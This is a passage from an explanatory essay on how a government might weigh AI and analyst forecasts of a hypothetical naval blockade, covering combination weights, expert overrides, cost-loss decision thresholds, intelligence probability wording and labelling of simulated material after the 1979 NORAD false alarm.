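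The test was somewhat unfair to people. Berger and colleagues used the competition's most accurate model, whose lead may have been partly luck, while the human forecasters were online recruits rather than intelligence analysts. The result is still a reason not to assume that a combination will always beat its best member. Berger and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone.

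The rule also suits diagnosis better than strategic warning. With a cut-off of 50%, the AI's 10% and the analyst's 40% both count as "no", so the prime minister would hear that they agree there will be no blockade. Her staff could instead ask whether the chance is high enough to justify filling the fuel tanks, and set the AI's cut-off at 5%. The AI's 10% would then count as "yes", and one worried analyst would be enough for a warning.

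#### A weaker forecaster can still help

An AI system can be less accurate than an expert analyst and still improve his forecasts. Suppose that in each of 100 past crises the analyst put the chance of a blockade at 40% and the AI put it at 10%, and 28 ended in a blockade. The AI's Brier score would be 0.234, worse than the analyst's 0.216. The analyst was 12 points too high on average and the AI was 30 points below him, so moving his forecast 12/30, or 40%, of the way towards the AI's gives 28% and a score of 0.202, better than either.

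*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) applied this idea to 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of the four language models tested scored about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). More flexible ways of combining them were not detectably better.

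The models helped most where few people had forecast or traded. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Maro's single analyst is more like a market with very few traders. A weight of 0.20 would move his 40% only to 34%. But these were older, freely available models that couldn't search the web. The best current systems roughly match professional forecasters on general questions, so they probably deserve much more weight.

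A model's stated confidence was useless for setting its weight, because it was no better than chance at identifying the questions on which the model would beat the existing forecast. The model's past results on similar questions were a better guide, ranking a question it won above one it lost about 68% of the time.

Showing the models the existing forecast made their own forecasts more accurate but roughly halved what they added to the pool, probably because they partly copied it. Maro's staff should therefore not tell the AI that the analyst said 40%, and should write down the analyst's forecast before he sees the AI's. Otherwise, they may count the same opinion twice.

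The improvement was small, and a separate test on 1,173 later questions was inconclusive. The improvement was slightly larger in percentage terms on the 72 original questions that came from ACLED's data on political violence, but with so few questions this could have been luck.

### When should an expert override the forecast?

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. The formula has no data on broken legs because they are rare, but a person can judge how this one will affect his plans without such data.

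For Maro, a broken leg might be an explosion that has wrecked the fuel depot Velania's fleet depends on. But if the explosion was in the news, a language-model forecaster has probably already read about it, whereas Meehl's formula could not have. The analyst's best reasons for overriding a modern system are that it has misread something, such as a ship's name or a treaty, or that he has private information.

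#### Private information

An analyst who has private information should use it to adjust the AI's forecast instead of discarding the forecast. Suppose a human source reports that Velania is training boarding parties, which is six times as likely if a blockade is coming as if it isn't. The AI's forecast of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then becomes odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. If the analyst reached his 40% this way, averaging it with the AI's 10% would give 25% and remove half the increase that the report justified.

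The analyst may overrate the report because it is secret. A comment on Arb's review cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and assumed it was better. If he treated the training as twenty times as likely before a blockade as at other times, he would put the chance of a blockade at 69%. Velania may also have staged the training for the agent to see.

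Secret information can still be decisive, as it apparently was in the American and British warnings about Ukraine in 2022. Stastny and Lehner also found that when readers moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from what an intelligence report implied, they tended to be right. Other analysts wrote those reports, so the finding may not apply to AI forecasts, but it suggests that expert disagreement can be informative.

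#### Too many broken legs

Experts can apply Meehl's exception too often. Suppose 5 forecasts in 100 miss something important. An analyst spots 4 of those 5, but also mistakenly sees a reason to override 19 of the other 95. He will override 23 forecasts and be justified in 4 of them.

The study of the confirmation tree provides some evidence of this. The machine's answer was overruled only when two people independently disagreed with it, yet accuracy would have been higher in all six datasets if nobody could have overruled it. In two of the datasets the people were dermatologists judging skin cancer, so a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. However, none of them had seen the machine's answers, and they might have overruled it less often if they had. The national security professionals in Logg's experiments did see an algorithm's advice, and they lost accuracy by giving it too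 little weight.

A sensible rule would let the analyst override the forecast only if he can name the fact behind his objection and show that the system lacked or misread it. He should also write down how much more likely that fact is if a blockade is coming than if one isn't, before anyone works out how it changes the forecast. If he can't do this, his 40% estimate should still count, but only at its usual weight. The same rule should apply when he wants to lower an alarming forecast, since Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, also had explanations for the departure of Soviet ships before the 1973 war.

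### When there is no error record

Bates and Granger's formula requires a long record of past forecasts, and almost no government has one for a rival's decisions to use force. With ten past cases, a measured correlation of 0.6 between the AI's errors and the experts' errors is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.89. Even if Maro knew the sizes of the errors exactly, the AI's weight could be from 0.68 to 1.58.

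One possible default is to keep the existing forecast, as Tiwari and colleagues do until 150 questions have resolved. This makes sense when the existing forecast is the price in a busy market. It makes less sense when the forecast comes from a single analyst, since experts in Green and Armstrong's research were hardly better than chance at predicting decisions in conflicts.

Equal weights are a better starting point for Maro. They require no estimates, so they can't be distorted by a few unusual cases. Berger and colleagues make a similar point about simple majority votes, which have proved surprisingly hard to beat with more sophisticated methods. With equal weights, the chance of a blockade is 21% or 25%, depending on the method.

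#### Borrowing a record

Maro could also start from the AI's and the analyst's records on ordinary political questions, and let results on hostile decisions gradually take over. Tiwari and colleagues use a rule of this kind for sources with few results. After *n* resolved questions of the special type, those results get a share of

n / (n + 50).

Suppose the AI's estimated weight is 0.7 based on ordinary questions, but 0.2 based on ten questions about hostile decisions. The ten questions get a share of 10/(10 + 50), or one-sixth, so the AI's combined weight is about 0.62. The 50 is a judgement, and a government that thinks hostile decisions are very different from ordinary politics could choose a smaller number.

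If the analyst has no scored forecasts, his habits may give some evidence of his skill. Martin cites a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein that ranks the signs of a good forecaster. Past accuracy comes first, followed by closeness to the consensus, habits such as frequent updating, traits such as intelligence, and finally knowledge of the subject. But closeness to the consensus would be a bad test for strategic warning, because it would have counted against anyone in Israel who expected war in October 1973.

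#### Finding the disagreement

Splitting the question can show where the two forecasts differ. Suppose they break down like this:

| | AI | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Velania's president orders a blockade | 20% | 50% |
| The blockade lasts three days if he orders it | 50% | 80% |
| Both | 10% | 40% |

The second question is practical, and the AI may have a good record on such questions. If Maro gives the AI twice the analyst's weight on that question and equal weight on the first, the weighted averages are 35% and 60%, which multiply to 21%. The staff can also ask the analyst why he is so much more confident than the AI that Velania could keep its ships at sea, and they may be able to check his reasons.

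The exact weights matter only if they would change what the government does. In the earlier example, unnecessary preparations would waste $20 million and an unprepared Maro would lose $1 billion in a blockade, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a blockade is above about 2%. Every figure from the AI's 10% to the analyst's 40% is well above that, so the prime minister can start preparing without deciding which forecast to trust.

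Calling up the reserves is a harder decision. If calling them up unnecessarily would cost $250 million, and calling them up when needed would prevent the same loss as before, she should do it only if the chance is above 20%. Equal weights put the chance just above 20%, and counting the AI twice puts it just below. No track record is good enough to settle such a small difference, so her staff would do better to find out what information the analyst has that the AI doesn't. A single report from a human agent could change the estimate much more than any choice of weights.

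## What should a leader require before acting on an AI forecast?

Maro's prime minister can fill the fuel tanks on a much weaker forecast than she would need to attack Velania's fleet. She should work out how high the probability must be to justify each action before she asks her staff for a better estimate. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for working this out.

### Start from the decision

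An action that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the event, *p*, is above *C*/*L*. Richardson derives this rule in *Predictability and economic value* by comparing average costs. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens, while not acting costs *L* only if it happens, which averages *p* × *L*. Acting therefore has the lower average cost when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is above *C*/*L*.

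Suppose the crisis has eased, and the staff now put the chance of a blockade within 90 days at 3–8%. A blockade would cost Maro $1 billion.

| Action | Cost | Worth taking if the chance is above | Decision at 3–8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the fuel tanks | $20 million | 2% | Yes |
| Charter standby tankers | $50 million | 5% | Unclear |
| Strike Velania's ships in port | $800 million | 80% | No |

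The staff don't need to narrow the range to decide about the fuel or the strike. Only the decision about the tankers depends on where in the range the true probability lies, so a better forecast would be worth getting only for that decision.

Thresholds as low as the one for fuel are common. Richardson cites studies that put *C*/*L* at 0.02–0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchard owner can therefore be right to protect the crop when the chance of damaging weather is only 5%.

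The prime minister should also refuse a system that only sounds an alarm or stays silent, because its designer has already chosen the threshold for her. In Richardson's example, a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead helped only users whose *C*/*L* was between 0.2 and 0.6. Maro's fuel, at 0.02, and its strike, at 0.8, would both fall outside that range. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a suitable threshold.

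#### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes the probabilities are well calibrated. Richardson recommends correcting them against the system's past results first, but Maro has too few past blockades to do this well.

It also assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share *e* of the loss, the threshold rises to

*C* / (*e* × *L*).

If full tanks would prevent only half the damage of a blockade, the prime minister should fill them when the chance of a blockade is above 4%, so a range of 3–8% is no longer enough to decide. If the strike would prevent 70% of the loss, it would cost $800 million to save $700 million, so it wouldn't be worth it even if a blockade were certain.

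A strike could also start a war that Velania hadn't planned. If that war would cost Maro another $2 billion, the strike would cost far more than the blockade, and no forecast could justify it on cost grounds. Quiet preparations such as storing fuel rarely carry this risk, so the same forecast can justify them without justifying a strike.

Richardson acknowledges two further assumptions, that the consequences can be expressed as numbers and that the user cares only about the average cost in the long run. Neither fits a government very well. It is hard to put a monetary value on deaths, and a country that loses its independence can't offset that loss with better results later.

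*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows how much the second assumption can matter. In a simulated example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and causes damage worth ten times the cost of protection. A warning system designed to minimise the average loss would give false alarms on 8% of quiet days, compared with 23% for one designed to limit the worst monthly losses. A government that might not survive a blockade therefore has a reason to fill its tanks even when the chance of one is somewhat below 2%. But fear of the worst outcome doesn't lower the threshold for a strike, because the strike could cause that outcome.

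Finally, the rule leaves out the option of acting later. If the tanks take four weeks to fill and the earliest likely blockade is ten weeks away, the prime minister can wait a few weeks for better evidence. If the earliest likely blockade is only five weeks away, she has to decide within a week.

### What official standards require

Intelligence agencies often give leaders a phrase instead of a percentage. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203, sets out which words analysts may use for which probabilities. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets the standards there, does the same in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

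| American term | Probability | British term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
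| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

These terms prevent some misunderstandings, but they are too broad for the prime minister's decision about fuel. She should save her money if the chance is 1% and fill the tanks if it is 4%, but "almost no chance" could mean either. The two countries' terms also differ, so an American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility".

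PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% can look more precise than it is. That is a fair concern, especially with an AI system that readily produces figures such as 7.3%. A range such as 3–8% avoids most of the false precision, and the prime minister can still compare it with her thresholds.

#### Probability and confidence

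Both standards separate the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. "A blockade is very unlikely" is about Velania, while "we have low confidence in this judgement" is about the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two in phrases like "high confidence that a blockade is unlikely".

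PHIA bases its ratings of high, moderate or low confidence on the information available, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A short statement then explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. American practice has been less consistent. The National Intelligence University reports that ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence without defining the levels, so agencies have used them in different ways.

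Tiwari and colleagues found that a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide, so the staff should rate their confidence in an AI forecast themselves. A low rating should also affect what the prime minister does. If her staff have low confidence because nobody has reported from Velania's main port for a month, sending someone to look may be better than asking the AI again.

#### Do the standards cover AI?

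Neither document mentions AI. ICD 203 applies to every analytic product, however analysts produced it, and requires them to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements. That arguably obliges them to disclose their use of an AI forecast, but the directive doesn't specify how much they must reveal about the system's record or instructions.

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, from the CETaS study of British officials, recommended that PHIA write guidance on this problem, with standard terms for the uncertainty in AI-based findings. PHIA's March 2025 guidance, published after that study, doesn't include any such terms. A leader who wants to know how much of a judgement came from AI should therefore ask directly.

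### What should accompany the forecast?

#### A defined event and date

A leader should require a forecast of the specific event that would cause the loss. Suppose the AI system gives a 30% chance of "coercive action at sea", but only a blockade of at least three days would cost Maro $1 billion, and the chance of that is 3%. If the prime minister compared the 30% with her 5% threshold for chartering tankers, she would charter them when the risk didn't justify it.

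The periods must match too. A 5% chance every 90 days adds up to

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

over a year, if the risk in each period is independent. If the fuel will keep for a year, she should compare its cost with the 19%, not the 5%. Filling the tanks may then be worthwhile even if the fuel costs several times as much as her staff expected.

#### The base rate

The base rate lets her judge whether the forecast adds anything and what she should do without one. By Richardson's rule, someone with no forecast should always protect against an event if its base rate is above *C*/*L*, and never if it is below. If comparable build-ups lead to a blockade 5% of the time, Maro should keep its tanks full during every build-up, even without an AI forecast. If the base rate is 1%, Maro should not do this by default, but a reliable forecast of 5% is a reason to fill the tanks.

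#### A record on similar questions

The prime minister needs to know how well the same version of the system has predicted hostile governments' decisions, not just its average score on elections and share prices. Its record is particularly important for cases where it gave probabilities close to the one in the current forecast.

She can use her thresholds to judge how good that record must be. Suppose the system has given about a 5% chance to each of 200 such events, and ten of them happened. If the true rate were only 2%, there would be less than a 1% chance of ten or more happening. The record would therefore be strong evidence that a 5% forecast justifies filling the tanks, even if the true rate were 4% or 7% rather than exactly 5%. No vendor is likely to have 200 such forecasts, so she should ask how many of the questions were comparable.

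#### Results under changed assumptions

A single figure can hide an assumption that determines the whole result. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. PHIA also wants analysts to distinguish between judgements that rely on information and those that rely entirely on assumptions.

Staff can do this quickly with an AI system by changing one assumption at a time and asking again. They might get 3% if Velania's president is secure in office and 8% if he faces a challenge from his own party. Both are above 2%, so the prime minister can fill the tanks without knowing which is true. If the first figure were 1%, she would need to find out more about his position before deciding. The system could be wrong in the same direction under every assumption, so the range isn't a margin of error.

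#### Human estimates made first

Analysts should record their own probabilities before they see the AI's, so that nobody counts the same opinion twice.

The prime minister should also write down, before seeing the forecast, the probability she would require for each action. A cabinet that wants to attack will be tempted to decide that a 60% chance of a blockade is enough, but it will find that harder if it has already recorded a threshold of 80%.

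#### A dissenting case

ODNI asks analysts to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event could have serious consequences, and to identify signs that would make an alternative more or less likely. This guards against the mistake Israeli intelligence made in 1973, when it interpreted good evidence to fit one assumption about Egypt.

In Maro, an analyst who disagrees with the forecast could write a page with her own probability and one thing the staff should see within two weeks if she is right. For example, a fleet that is only exercising should start returning to its home ports. An AI system could write the page too, but it can argue for almost any position on request, so a dissent means more when a named analyst believes it.

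### A label on simulated material

Staff also need to mark every scenario, simulated decision and exercise report as invented, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a simulated mass missile attack on the United States as if it were real.

The attack was a simulation. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explains that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test of new warning software was supposed to use an off-line backup system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the U.S. nuclear bomber and missile force. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne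 command post took off without the president aboard.

Accounts of the cause differ. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong exercise tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says much the same. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from a software test and moved "inexplicably" into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure couldn't be reproduced.

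Officials also disagree about how dangerous the incident was. *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission to NATO* says that every command identified the data as false in less than six minutes and that no strategic nuclear unit moved towards a higher alert. But the telegram was meant to reassure allies, and it doesn't mention the airborne command post. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false warnings in this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

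Independent evidence helped to expose the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that radar sites saw no missiles and that low tension between Washington and Moscow had made officers sceptical from the start. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the American warning system was designed to rely on two physical signals: satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars tracked the missiles. Test data in a headquarters computer couldn't change what a distant radar detected. Maro needs a similar check that doesn't pass through its AI system, such as an observer who can see whether Velania's ships have left port.

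#### Labels that survive copying

After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that staff no longer tested software on the live system. But NORAD still checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, causing false alarms, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then switched to a test message that had no space for a number of missiles.

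That change is a good model for AI-generated material. A heading that says "exercise" can disappear when someone copies a paragraph or asks for a summary, so staff should build the label into the file and every part of the text.

Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. One AI assistant summarises a missile strike invented for an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and the officer in charge sees three reports that seem to confirm each other. The article suggests that exercise directors deliberately remove a label and track how far the false report spreads. Maro could also run this test with little effort.

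### Should AI predict outcomes at all?

Some researchers would avoid many of these difficulties by not asking AI for predictions. Leo Keay argues in an article for RUSI that AI's real value is in "mapping pathways", the different routes by which a crisis might escalate or end. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs simulated crises, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under different conditions.

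A set of possible pathways suits the evidence better than a precise forecast. Experts can check whether a pathway is possible and what would interrupt it, but nobody can check whether the chance of a nuclear war is 0.1% or 1%. A set of pathways may also discourage leaders from trusting one simple story about how a war would go. Keay considers such trust a major cause of strategic disasters.

However, the approach doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. Keay reports that simulated leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they face conventional defeat, and that stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining are the most common endings. These are frequencies across simulation runs, which a leader could easily mistake for odds. Keay adds that his tabletop exercises supported the finding about conventional defeat, but this support is less convincing because the model's inputs also included lessons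 from wargames.

A leader choosing which pathways to prepare for can't avoid probabilities either. If an AI system finds 40 ways for Velania to attack and preparing for each costs $20 million, preparing for all of them would cost $800 million, as much as the strike. Suppose a blockade has a 5% chance and would cost $1 billion, while missile strikes on the port have a 0.5% chance and would cost $3 billion. The expected losses are $50 million and $15 million, so a $20 million precaution that worked completely would be worth buying against the blockade but not against the missiles. A cabinet that refused to estimate the chances might prepare for the missiles because they would do more damage.

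But a map of pathways can make the necessary estimate much easier. Full fuel tanks would help Maro if it were blockaded, if the strait were mined, or if tanker companies refused to sail. If each of these would cost about $1 billion without the fuel, the prime minister only needs to know whether the chance of at least one is above 2%, not the probability of each. Her staff may be able to agree on that even if they disagree about the rest.

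To justify a strike, however, she would need to be at least 80% sure that Velania was about to follow one particular pathway, and she would need evidence from Velania to be that sure.
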